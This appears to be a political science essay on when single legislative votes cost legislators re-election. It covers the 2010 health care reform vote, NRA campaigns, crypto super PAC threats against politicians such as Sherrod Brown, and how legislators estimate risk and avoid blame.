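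Nyhan and colleagues used mediation analysis to attribute most of the penalty to this image. They estimated how much supporting the reform changed the ideological distance voters saw between themselves and the member, and how much that distance changed voters' willingness to vote for the member. They combined the two estimates to calculate the part of the penalty due to the member's image.

This would explain how one vote could hurt a member's chances of re-election more than a large shift in their whole record. Most constituents don't notice a member drifting left over hundreds of obscure roll calls, but they can tell at once from a famous vote what kind of Democrat they have.

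The mechanism is less certain than the penalty. The survey recorded voters' opinions of a member's ideology and their choice of candidate in the same campaign, so it can't show which came first. Some people may have decided to vote against a Democrat because of health care, and then described that Democrat as very liberal. Perceived ideology and vote choice would then be correlated even if the member's image hadn't affected anyone's vote.

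A 5-point penalty is also hard to reconcile with Bonica and Cox's model in a typical district, then or now. If only a quarter of voters were still choosing between candidates, losing 5 points across the electorate would mean losing 20 points among that quarter over a single vote. But Democrats who held conservative seats had won them with the votes of people who backed Republicans for president. Those districts must have had far more voters willing to judge a candidate separately from the party, so a large penalty there is believable.

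### Whether the votes cost Democrats the House

Estimates of lost seats varied much more than estimates of lost votes. McGhee first calculated that if every defeated Democrat had voted no on all four bills, the party would have won 32 more seats, enough to keep its majority. He doubted this result because hardly any Democrat had voted against all four. When he changed only one vote per defeated Democrat, the gain fell to 12 seats.

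He and Sides later tried changing only the votes on health care and cap-and-trade, reasoning that Democrats had little choice about rescuing the economy. Democrats would have won about 24 more seats, leaving Republicans barely in control of the House. They concluded that none of their estimates showed that the votes were definitely why Democrats lost the House.

The 2012 study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It simulated what would have happened if Democrats from districts where Obama won less than 60% of the vote in 2008 had switched to no on health care reform alone. Masket wrote in *Obamacare* (Enik Rising, 2012) that in most of these simulations the party kept at least 25 more seats, enough to hold the House.

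The two verdicts are closer than they sound, because both analyses found that the votes probably lost Democrats a couple of dozen seats in 2010. Democrats won 193 seats and needed 218 for a majority, so 25 more would have been just enough and 24 would have left them one short. Both estimates have a margin of error of many seats, so neither can settle who would have won the House without those votes.

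So many seats depended on the votes because so many races were close. McGhee noted that changing the defeated Democrats' votes moved the party's share of the national House vote by less than one percentage point.

The simulations also estimate what would have happened if dozens of members had switched their votes and nothing else had changed. But the reform passed by 219 votes to 212, so four switches would have defeated it, and nobody knows how Democrats would have done in the election if it had failed.

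Masket and Greene identified eight supporters of the reform, among them Tom Perriello of Virginia and John Spratt of South Carolina, who lost so narrowly that they would have won had they voted no. They first listed nine, but a reader pointed out that Alan Mollohan of West Virginia had lost in the primary. They also named five Democrats who voted no and survived but would have lost if they had voted yes. These lists assume that a yes vote hurt every member by the average amount, so they are better evidence about the group than about any one member.

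### Why the bank rescue seemed to cost nothing

McGhee and Sides found no penalty for Democrats who had voted for the unpopular bank rescue. They suggest that these members had political cover because George W. Bush, a Republican president, had proposed it and a substantial number of Republicans in Congress had voted for it. A Republican challenger who attacked a Democrat over the rescue would also have been attacking fellow Republicans. Only eight House Republicans voted for cap-and-trade, so challengers could freely attack Democrats who had supported it.

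That explanation is sensible, but the timing of the votes could also explain the result. The House passed the bank rescue about a month before the 2008 election, so voters could have punished their representatives for it then. McGhee's original model controlled for each district's 2008 House vote. If the later version did too, it would not have shown any votes that representatives had already lost over the rescue.

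The way McGhee and Sides classified members could also have hidden a penalty. They counted anyone who hadn't taken part in a vote as a no, including members not yet in office, so all the Democrats first elected in November 2008 counted as opponents of the rescue. Many of them had won Republican-leaning districts in a very good year for their party and were at risk of losing by 2010. Unless the model's controls fully captured that weakness, counting them as opponents would have made the members who voted for the rescue look stronger by comparison.

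So the bank rescue is only weak evidence that political cover protects members, though it would be surprising if cover gave no protection. Cover from the other party helps little in a primary, where a challenger can attack both parties' leaders for agreeing with each other.

### Whether the supporters were already in trouble

The Democrats who voted for health care reform mostly represented safer districts than those who voted against it. Any differences between districts that the researchers failed to adjust for would therefore probably have made the penalty look smaller than it was. This is one reason to doubt that the supporters would have lost ground anyway.

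Differences between the members themselves are a more serious worry. A Democrat who had spent years building a conservative reputation was more likely to oppose the reform and more likely to survive a Republican year. Comparing such a member with a more liberal colleague from a similar district would exaggerate how much supporting the reform hurt a member's chances. McGhee added a general measure of ideology to his model, and the effect of the big votes remained. He also found the same effect whether or not he controlled for campaign money, which suggests that supporters didn't do worse merely because their opponents had more to spend.

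If supporters of health care reform were just weak candidates, supporters of the stimulus and cap-and-trade should have looked weak too, since they were largely the same people. But among the 41 Democrats in Masket and Greene's sample, only the health care vote made a clear difference. This is some evidence that supporting the reform hurt them, although the pattern is less clear in McGhee and Sides's larger sample.

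Only 34 House Democrats voted against the reform, and not all of them ran again, so all these estimates depend on how a few dozen people did. If several had unusual local strengths that the studies didn't measure, the estimates would overstate the penalty. The studies also leave out Democrats who retired, and Masket's readers couldn't agree on which retirements, if any, the reform had caused.

Together, these studies are good evidence that Democrats in conservative districts lost several points by voting for health care reform. The evidence is about as good as it gets for a single roll call, because independent teams using different samples and methods got similar numbers.

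### When a single vote has been costly

The strongest pattern, found by McGhee and Sides, is that Democrats who voted for health care reform or cap-and-trade lost more of the vote in more Republican districts. They estimated that Nick Rahall, who represented a very Republican part of West Virginia, lost 4.7 points for supporting health care reform. Ike Skelton of Missouri lost an estimated 5.7 for supporting cap-and-trade, well over twice the average. Members in such districts also had fewer votes to spare. Only the stimulus seemed to hurt Democrats everywhere.

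Partisan conflict matters too, but it isn't enough to make a vote hurt members at the polls. Almost no House Republicans voted for the Dodd-Frank law on financial regulation, and the vote to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces also divided the parties, yet Highton found no clear penalty for supporting either. Health care reform probably differed because of its publicity. Congress argued about it for a year, and it dominated the news and the campaign in a way that banking rules never did. Nyhan and colleagues suspected that the publicity a vote generates, more than the vote itself, changes how constituents see a member.

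The electoral damage also seems to come quickly. By 2012 most of the Democrats whom the reform could hurt had already lost, and those who remained had fairly safe seats. Masket therefore thought the reform might do little further harm in House races, though it might still hurt a few senators who had not faced voters in 2010.

Votes have hurt members of Congress in elections when the issue divided the parties, no one in the other party supported the member's position, the vote received enormous publicity, and the member's district leaned toward the other party. Health care reform met all four conditions, so nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether a vote that met only two or three would have hurt members at all.

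Few votes receive that much publicity without help. In 2010 that help came from the Republican Party and the news media. An organised group can also draw attention to a vote that the public would otherwise forget, as the National Rifle Association did with the 1994 vote to ban assault weapons.

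## How organised opponents make a vote costly

Legislators can lose votes over a position that most of their constituents support. This can happen when the position angers an intense minority, a small group of voters who decide their vote on that one issue. The legislator loses nearly all of them and gains little from the majority, most of whom vote on other issues. A wealthy group can also hurt the legislator, even if no voters care about its issue, because it can attack on any subject that sways voters. Voters may never learn which bill provoked the attack.

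Gun owners are the best-known intense minority in American politics, while the cryptocurrency industry has relied on money. Both have influenced legislators partly through threats, so their spending and the number of politicians they defeat are poor measures of their power.

### Guns and the intense minority

In May 1994 the House voted by 216 to 214 to ban many semi-automatic "assault weapons", a policy that most Americans favoured. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, campaigned against members who had supported the ban. In November the Democrats lost 54 seats and their majority. President Bill Clinton, who had signed the ban into law, said in 1995 that 20 members had lost their seats because of it.

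Clinton's figure is hard to check because Democrats had other problems that year. They had raised taxes in 1993 and failed to pass health care reform. Tom Foley, the Speaker of the House, lost his seat in Washington State after the NRA campaigned against him, but he had also gone to court to overturn term limits that the state's voters had approved.

The earlier formula for turning lost votes into lost seats gives a rough estimate of how large a penalty Clinton's figure of 20 lost seats requires. A 2-point penalty raises the risk of defeat by about 19 percentage points for a member who would otherwise expect 52% of the vote. At that rate, losing 20 seats would require just over 100 supporters of the ban in races that close. Only 177 Democrats voted for the ban, many of them from safe city districts, so a 2-point penalty is too small. A 5-point penalty would require about 43 such members,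 which is more plausible. Clinton's figure therefore implies that the ban hurt its supporters about as much as health care reform did in 2010. One voter in twenty would have had to switch sides, which a strong lobby could perhaps achieve in a rural district full of gun owners.

The link between a gun vote and a defeat is much clearer in Colorado. In 2013 its Democratic legislature required background checks for private gun sales and limited magazines to 15 rounds. Opponents collected enough signatures to force recall elections, in which voters decide whether to remove an official before the term ends. They targeted state Senate president John Morse and state senator Angela Giron, both Democrats who had helped pass the laws. Both lost that September, Morse by a few hundred votes, although supporters of gun control had spent several times as much as opponents.

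Polls that summer found that a large majority of Coloradans supported background checks, though the new laws were unpopular as a package. But few people vote in a recall, and those who do tend to care about the issue behind it. Only about one in five registered voters in Morse's district took part. Election officials had planned to mail every voter a ballot, but a court ruling stopped them.

Low turnout makes a committed minority more powerful. Suppose that 4,000 people in a district of 100,000 registered voters will always vote against a supporter of gun control. They cast about 7% of the votes if 60,000 people vote, but 20% if only 20,000 do. Primaries also have low turnout, so an intense minority is more dangerous there than in a general election. Democrats won both Colorado seats back in November 2014, when many more people voted.

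Few technology companies can call on anywhere near this many committed voters. A company that wants to punish a legislator usually has to spend money to do it, or convince the legislator that it will.

### How a threat works without spending

Interest groups often spend surprisingly little on politics. In 1998 US government support was worth about $1 billion to sugar producers, yet the industry's political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, contributed only $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that such groups also get results from money they never spend, by threatening to give it to a politician's opponent.

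In their example, a group offers the stronger of two candidates $2,000 to support its policy and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses.

| The stronger candidate's decision | She receives | Her opponent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Support the group's policy | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing would leave the stronger candidate $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she will concede as much as she would for a $12,000 gift without a threat. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate. The group will give her $2,000 if he supports the policy but $10,000 if he alone refuses, so refusing would leave him $8,000 worse off relative to her. The group therefore gets $20,000 worth of concessions from the two candidates for $2,000.

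In a close race the group may spend nothing. Either candidate could win, so it wants both to support its policy, and giving money to one would weaken its threat against the other. When one candidate is likely to win easily, only that candidate's support matters much, so the group can reward them. The model therefore predicts that industry groups will give mainly to sure winners and never to both sides of the same race.

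Chamon and Kaplan tested these predictions on House elections from 1984 to 1990. Committees that gave substantial sums to both parties rarely supported opposing candidates in the same race, and they gave mostly to candidates who won easily. Both patterns fit the model, but they don't prove that the groups made threats. A company might give money to a sure winner because it wants the winner to take its calls. A successful threat also wouldn't appear in campaign finance records, because the group wouldn't have had to spend the money.

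Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, reach a similar conclusion about bribes. Their title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave officials between a bribe and a bullet, but their model also covers smear campaigns and negative advertising. An official accepts a corrupt offer if:

b ≥ c − p

Here b is the bribe, c is the dollar value of the guilt and risk the official takes on by yielding, and p is the harm the group will do if the official refuses. If c is $50,000, a group that makes no threat must pay $50,000. A group that can credibly threaten $40,000 of harm needs to pay only $10,000. The official then ends up $40,000 worse off than if the group had left them alone, whether they yield or refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats discourage able people from seeking office.

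A group that threatens to punish officials has to pay for the punishment only when one of them refuses to comply. The more officials it frightens into complying, the less it spends, so a powerful group can spend as little as one that nobody takes seriously.

The law used to restrict these threats by limiting contributions. In the 1998 election cycle, a committee could give a candidate at most $10,000. Eleven of the sugar industry's 17 committees had that much in reserve, so together they could have threatened each House winner with $110,000 for an opponent. Across all 435 seats, those threats would have totaled $48 million, about 40 times what the industry's committees actually gave House candidates. A super PAC faces no such limit because it doesn't give to candidates, so it can threaten a single legislator with its whole budget.

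A super PAC can use the same money to threaten many legislators at once. If it has $10 million, it can tell 50 legislators that it will spend the full amount against anyone who defies it. The threat is believable as long as only one legislator does. If ten defy it together, it has only $1 million to spend against each. Legislators who might back a bill are therefore safer acting as a group than leaving one champion to take the risk.

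Both models assume that the group will carry out its threat, but it isn't obvious why it would. By the next election the legislator has already defied the group, and punishment is expensive and can't change the vote. Punishment makes sense mainly as a warning to other legislators, or as a way to elect somebody friendlier. A warning works best if other legislators notice it, so a well-known champion is a better target than an obscure supporter. Leading the Future's decision to make Alex Bores its first target is consistent with this.

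### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

The cryptocurrency industry has issued the most prominent such warning in recent American elections, through its main super PAC, Fairshake. Fairshake's chief backers include the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It doesn't need voters to care about crypto, because its advertisements can attack a candidate on other grounds. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate. The advertisements questioned her honesty and didn't mention the industry.

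Later that year it targeted Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. According to Blockworks' *Republican candidate Bernie Moreno defeats incumbent Sherrod Brown for US Senate seat*, a super PAC affiliated with Fairshake had spent more than $34 million supporting Brown's Republican opponent by the end of October. Brown lost by 50.1% to 46.5%.

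The industry claimed credit immediately. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes Fairshake as announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, drew the lesson for other politicians: "Being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

But Donald Trump's 11.2-point win in Ohio on the same day was a more obvious problem for Brown than crypto, because few people now split their votes between the parties. Brown did 7.6 points better than his party's presidential candidate despite Fairshake's spending. He might well have lost even if Fairshake had spent nothing.

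In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, and the crypto industry again tried to defeat him. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million attacking Brown. Brown won. He led by 48.5% to 46.6% when CNN called the race with 88% of the vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026).

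Brown might have won by more without the crypto money, so his victory doesn't show that the money had no effect. Nor did his 2024 loss show that it was decisive. Trump had become very unpopular by 2026, and a political scientist whom Stevenson interviewed before the vote called this the biggest factor in the race. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credit Brown's focus on the cost of living. The two races show that a change in the national mood can outweigh a near doubling of an industry's spending.

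### What advertising can buy

Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a colleague measured how television advertising affected more than 4,500 American races from 2000 to 2018. They compared neighbouring counties in the same state that received their television from different cities. These counties tend to be similar, but their residents see different amounts of political advertising. Simply comparing candidates who advertised a lot with those who advertised less would not have isolated the effect of advertising, because campaigns spend more where they expect it to help.

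The effects were small and differed greatly between offices. The table shows how much a candidate gained by airing 100 more advertisements than the other side in the last two months of a campaign.

| Office | Gain in share of the two-party vote |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04 points |
| Governor | 0.06 points |
| US House | 0.08 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 points |
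| State treasurer | 0.35 points |

Advertising seems to work better in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 15% of respondents couldn't say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 47% for House candidates. The ads appeared to work mostly by changing opinions of the candidates, with little effect on which party's supporters turned out. Vavreck, in The New Republic's *do political ads even work*, describes the effects as small and short-lived but possibly important in a close race.

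These estimates can help test Fairshake's claim about 2024. They imply that an additional vote in a Senate race cost about $200 at 2016 prices. At that rate, $34 million of advertising would have gained 170,000 votes. Brown lost by about 206,000. If everyone the advertisements persuaded would otherwise have voted for Brown, they changed the margin by 340,000 votes, more than enough to account for his defeat.

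For 2026, the same calculation implies that $64 million bought Husted 320,000 votes, or at least 7% of the total in a typical Ohio midterm. It also implies that without the money, Brown would have won by around 16 points in a state that Trump had carried by 11. That is hard to believe, even in such a good year for Democrats.

Spending on this scale therefore probably costs much more than $200 a vote. Super PACs also pay more for airtime than candidates do, and both sides advertised so heavily that few Ohioans can have lacked information. Stevenson cites an estimate that advertising in the 2026 race passed $500 million, so crypto groups paid for only about an eighth of it. In 2024, crypto groups may have made a close race somewhat worse for Brown, but the evidence doesn't support Fairshake's claim to have removed him from the Senate.

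Advertising may have larger effects in primaries. The study covered only general elections, but its explanation should apply even more strongly when voters can't choose by party label. Turnout is also lower, so every thousand voters a campaign persuades make up a larger share of the vote. A super PAC is therefore more dangerous to a safety law's champion in a primary, but a rival super PAC can also help more. AI companies have funded groups on both sides of the regulation debate, including Leading the Future and Public First.

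### A win rate padded with safe seats

After the 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent on, a success rate of about 92%. White, a critic of the industry who tracks its spending, separated the races by how close they were expected to be and got slightly different totals:

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
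|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

In the project, a competitive race is one that forecasters rated a toss-up or leaning to one side (White, *Election results*).

A group with no influence on voters could achieve nearly the same overall win rate. If it backed 74 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning, and chose sides in 18 competitive races by flipping a coin, it would expect to win about 81 of the 92, or 88%. Backing more candidates in safe seats would raise the rate further. Coin flips would pick at least 10 winners in the 18 competitive races about 41% of the time, so Fairshake's record in those races isn't evidence that it can change results. The record also doesn't show that the money had no effect, since some of the candidates Fairshake supported might have done worse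 without it.

White calls this the "back the winners" strategy. The network gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards their loyalty and improves its record. The pattern was similar in 2024, when Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate. That year, according to White, 82% of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning.

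These gifts may still buy influence, which is why industry groups in Chamon and Kaplan's model give to sure winners. But a gift to a sure winner doesn't show whether the group can defeat someone who refuses to cooperate, and its threat is frightening because of that ability.

Fairshake's spending was less successful than its win rate suggests. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. It lost three of its four competitive general elections, including Ohio. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent nearly $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging a Republican senator in a strongly Republican state.

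Crypto groups did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. This is consistent with advertising working better when voters know less, but the groups may also have been better at picking winners in those races. Their most expensive failure was in Illinois, where they spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate primary and then the seat.

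### What a failed attack does to the next threat

A threat's influence on legislators depends on how much harm they expect from it, so a failed attack on one legislator can weaken the threat to others. Suppose again that election results typically miss the forecast by 4 points, and that a legislator expects 52% of the vote. If she believes an attack would lower her share by 4 points, defying the group raises her risk of losing from 31% to 69%. If a failed attack on someone else convinces her that an attack on her would lower it by only 1 point, her risk rises to 40%. The group then has to offer her more for the same concession, even if it has as much money as before.

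A cautious legislator wouldn't change her estimate of the damage Fairshake could do that much because of one race, especially in a year when so many Republicans lost. But many politicians seem to have concluded a lot from Brown's defeat in 2024, which was equally hard to interpret. Fairshake gained a reputation from that defeat, which it may not have caused, and it can lose that reputation through a loss that may not be its fault. Before a group attacks, legislators can only guess how much damage it could do, and some will imagine the worst, which becomes less believable after the group visibly fails.

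The threat had limits even before Brown's return. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that Democratic opposition blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, in the Senate that September. But the members whom the industry had helped elect in 2024 later worked together to pass a law promoting stablecoins, crypto tokens backed by dollars. The industry's money may have been more useful for electing allies than for frightening opponents.

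A group can also weaken its own threat by attacking politicians who haven't defied it, because legislators have less reason to cooperate if cooperating doesn't protect them. Osborn had spoken positively about crypto, but his opponent sat on the Senate Banking Committee and was already an ally. In Alabama, crypto groups helped elect the Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024. Two years later they spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting a Republican challenger, but Figures won.

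Attacks can also backfire. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a smear may suggest to the public that its target is honest, but only if people know who is behind it. Lang and Price report that some progressive candidates in the 2026 Democratic primaries successfully attacked their opponents over their ties to crypto. A champion who can tell voters who is paying for the advertisements may therefore recover some of the lost support, and perhaps attract donors.

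Fairshake and its allies remain a threat even when they lose races, because they have enough money to try again. Crypto groups had raised roughly $260 million for the midterms and spent about $170 million, which leaves about $90 million for future races. The day after the election, Fairshake's spokesman told new and returning members of Congress that they had a choice to make. Little-known candidates facing a primary probably have the most reason to listen, because they can't count on a famous name or a national swing.

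## How legislators judge the risk and protect themselves

To judge the electoral risk of a bill, legislators have to guess how many constituents oppose it, how many will hear about their part in it, and how many will still care on election day. Researchers have collected such guesses from thousands of politicians and compared some of them with voter surveys, which showed that many were far off.

### What legislators think their districts want

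*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports an October 2014 survey of about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with each of several statements. The researchers compared these estimates with a national survey that put nearly identical statements to 56,200 people that year.

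| Statement | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Give legal status to undocumented immigrants with jobs and clean records | 46% | 37% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
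| Let police question people they suspect are undocumented | 38% | 50% |

On all seven issues, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than the survey suggested. Republicans made larger errors, underestimating support for background checks by 42 points, compared with 32 points for Democrats. Candidates in close districts were only slightly more accurate than others, and candidates who had taken more polls were no more accurate.

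The most likely explanation is that politicians judge public opinion by the people who contact them. Gun owners are nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, and NRA members nearly four times as likely, so an intense minority can look like a majority to a legislator. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. Few people write to state legislators about AI models, so a handful of messages from local companies could be most of what a legislator hears on the subject.

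But the politicians may have judged voters better than the table suggests. When states put background checks to a referendum, support fell well short of the survey's 84%. About 59% of voters approved them in Washington State in 2014 and just over 50% in Nevada in 2016, while Maine rejected them in 2016 with about 48% in favour. A legislator who guessed 48% would have been far below the survey figure but close to the results in Nevada and Maine. Some legislators may be forecasting what Arnold called potential preferences, the opinions people would hold after a campaign. This can't fully explain their estimates, because Republican and Democratic candidates for the same seat gave different estimates of the same voters.

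The conservative tilt may also be specific to the period studied. Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview about a later study, describes a different error, in which elites assume that the public shares their own views. Legislators who make this error would underestimate opposition to AI regulation if they favour it and overestimate opposition if they dislike it. In *Inaccurate politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023) asked 866 politicians in four countries outside the United States to estimate public support for various policies, and found that they did so poorly.

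### How closely legislators think voters watch

In 2018 and 2019, researchers asked members of parliament in Belgium, Germany, Canada and Switzerland how much voters' knowledge of a member's work and positions affects how they vote. Soontjens reports in *Do politicians anticipate voter control?* that 65% of the 782 who answered chose 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Members whose work should have been better known to the public felt no more closely watched than the others.

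Soontjens's *The awareness paradox* compared beliefs of this kind with what voters knew. On average, Belgian members of parliament estimated that 26% of their party's voters knew the member had recently asked a particular parliamentary question. When Soontjens showed voters such questions with a list of ten names, 2% picked the right member, fewer than would have done so by guessing. The 26% comes from only 59 members, since most would not give a number, and identifying the right politician is a demanding test. But 149 members also estimated how many of their voters could link a recent proposal to their party, and their estimate of 35% was about twice the actual 17%.

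Most Belgian members thought the public knew little about politics but regarded their own question as an exception. Of the 113 who explained their reasoning, 70 mentioned news coverage and 44 mentioned social media. This pattern may help explain why so few American state legislators told Rogers that voters know whom to blame for bad policies. Legislators can believe that voters notice almost nothing and still expect them to notice the one bill that an opponent might use.

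Soontjens discusses several reasons politicians might feel so closely watched. They spend much of their time with people who follow politics. Winners also like to think they earned their victories. In a 1960s American study by John Kingdon, 65% of winning candidates believed their positions on issues had affected the result, compared with 35% of losers. The political scientist Morris Fiorina offered a simpler reason: "The costs of defeat are so enormous that the probability of defeat pales."

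Fiorina's argument doesn't require legislators to misjudge the odds. A legislator who cares about both a bill and a career should vote yes only if:

B > r × L

- B is the value the legislator places on supporting the bill.
- r is the amount that a yes vote adds to the probability of defeat.
- L is the value of keeping the seat.

If a legislator values the seat 30 times as much as the bill, they should vote no whenever a yes vote adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to the risk of losing. Assuming, as before, that results typically miss the forecast by 4 points, a 2-point penalty adds about 7 points of risk for a member who expects 57% of the vote and half a point for one who expects 62%, so only the second should vote yes. But if the safer member believes the penalty is 6 points, they will think the risk rises by more than 6 points and vote no as well. Overestimating a penalty therefore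 matters most for members whose seats are safe enough to withstand the actual one.

Politicians' expectations also depend on their general beliefs about voters. For *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) asked 982 politicians in 11 countries and about 12,000 citizens eight questions about how people vote. Nearly three-quarters of the politicians, but only about a third of the citizens, were "democratic realists", who see voters as short-sighted, poorly informed and loyal to groups more than policies. Compared with citizens, politicians were especially likely to think that voters decide on one or two issues, focus on the short term, and blame politicians for events outside their control. The United States was not among the 11 countries, but Lucas, Sheffer and Loewen (2024) studied similar beliefs among American and Canadian politicians and found that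 these beliefs were related to how the politicians spent their time.

A politician who is a democratic realist will expect little gratitude for championing a safety law, but may also expect voters to unfairly blame whoever is in office for an AI accident. That expectation gives the politician some reason to be on record as having tried to prevent one.

### How senators vote as an election approaches

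Politicians' behavior near elections is better evidence of what they fear than their statements to researchers. US senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats come up for election every two years. So on any vote, some senators are about to face voters while others have at least four years left.

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2018), in *Guns, Environment, and Abortion*, used this schedule to study 14 votes on guns, 397 on the environment and 51 on reproductive rights, all held by 2012. They argue that guns and the environment each have an intense minority on only one side, gun owners and environmentalists respectively. They therefore expect Democrats to move towards gun owners as an election approaches, and Republicans towards environmentalists. They expect no such shift on abortion, because it has intense minorities on both sides.

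The votes fit these predictions. Democrats in the last two years of their terms were about 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to vote as gun-rights groups wanted than Democrats earlier in their terms. The difference was about 10 points when the researchers compared each senator's votes at different points in the election cycle. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, voted with the gun groups only once, in 2008, which was the only time a gun vote fell in the last two years of his term. Republicans' votes on guns didn't change near an election, but they became more likely to support environmental rules. Neither party's votes on abortion changed.

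Senators who were not seeking re-election did not shift, as they should have if something other than voters explained the pattern, such as growing seniority or the kinds of bill that come up late in a term. The shifts also appeared only in states where the intense minority was medium-sized. Senators can ignore a tiny minority, and a very large one is too risky to oppose even early in a term.

The gun result rests on only 14 votes. Comparisons of the same senator at different times pass the usual 5% significance threshold, but several comparisons between different senators fall just short of it. The effect is also modest, since a shift of 10 points means that about one Democratic vote in ten depended on timing.

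Senators who switch must believe that voters will have forgotten or forgiven their earlier votes. If they are right, the safest time to vote on a controversial technology bill is soon after an election. House members and most state representatives rarely have that option, because they face voters every two years. A bill's author can rely less on voters forgetting, because an opponent can bring up the law for as long as it exists.

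### What legislators do when they cannot run again

Term limits create a different test, because they remove the prospect of re-election altogether. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, gathered records of about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes from state legislatures with term limits. They compared roughly 6,000 legislators' behaviour in their final permitted term with their own behaviour in earlier terms, then subtracted the change among other legislators over the same period:

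effect = (change for the legislator who cannot run) − (change for comparable legislators who can)

Suppose a legislator who sponsored 12 bills in an earlier term sponsors 8 in the final one, while comparable colleagues go from 12 to 11. The method attributes the extra fall of 3 bills to being unable to run again. Comparing legislators with their own past avoids a problem in earlier studies. People who win often enough to reach a term limit are probably better politicians than those who lose early, so comparing the two groups would mix up talent with incentives.

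On average, legislators who could no longer run for reelection sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Their ideological positions did not shift systematically in either direction. More than 80,000 ratings by interest groups also showed no obvious pattern on particular issues.

If fear of voters had kept many state legislators from positions they privately preferred, their voting should have changed once term limits barred them from seeking reelection. It did not, which suggests that most were already voting as they wished. But some termed-out legislators run for other offices and still have voters and donors to please. Also, a measure built from thousands of votes would barely change if legislators voted differently on one technology bill.

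Using a different method, Matsusaka similarly found that legislators followed their own ideology 72% of the time when it conflicted with their constituents' preferences. Legislators without term limits were no more likely to side with constituents than those with them.

The drop in sponsorship is perhaps the more interesting result for champions. Legislators write more bills when they face an election, presumably because they think sponsoring bills helps them win. An ambitious legislator may therefore see an AI safety bill as an asset, at least until a wealthy opponent starts fighting it.

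### How legislators avoid blame

Legislators can also write and pass a law in ways that make punishment less likely. In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Arnold's theory of traceability leads to much the same tactics. Technology laws contain many examples, but most of these provisions also have ordinary practical justifications, so they don't prove that legislators were trying to avoid blame.

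Legislators can spread blame by assembling a large majority from both parties, which Weaver called circling the wagons. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated fakes. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, without a roll-call vote, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. A challenger from either party would have found almost nothing to attack. But majorities that large are easiest to assemble for bills that are already popular, as this one was, when members need the protection least.

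Bundling a risky measure with other bills gives legislators another reason to cite for their vote. In April 2024 Congress attached a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or face a US ban to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Few technology laws have threatened so many voters with a loss they would notice the same day. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and a senator facing angry TikTok users could say the vote was about arming Ukraine. House members could make that argument less easily because they had already voted on the TikTok measure by itself in March.

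The TikTok law also shows the value of a delayed start. The version the House passed in March gave the owner about six months to sell. The final law gave 270 days, which moved the deadline from October 2024 to 19 January 2025. The extension was reasonable because a sale of that size takes time, and it also ensured that nobody would lose the app before the November election.

Legislators can leave the unpopular details to an agency. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress directed the federal car safety regulator to require technology in new cars that detects drunk drivers. That left the agency to decide how the technology would work and how often it could wrongly stop a sober driver. The agency missed its three-year deadline for writing the rule. But House members still had to take a side in 2023, when opponents who called the technology a "kill switch" forced a vote on cutting off its funding.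 The proposal failed, 229 to 201.

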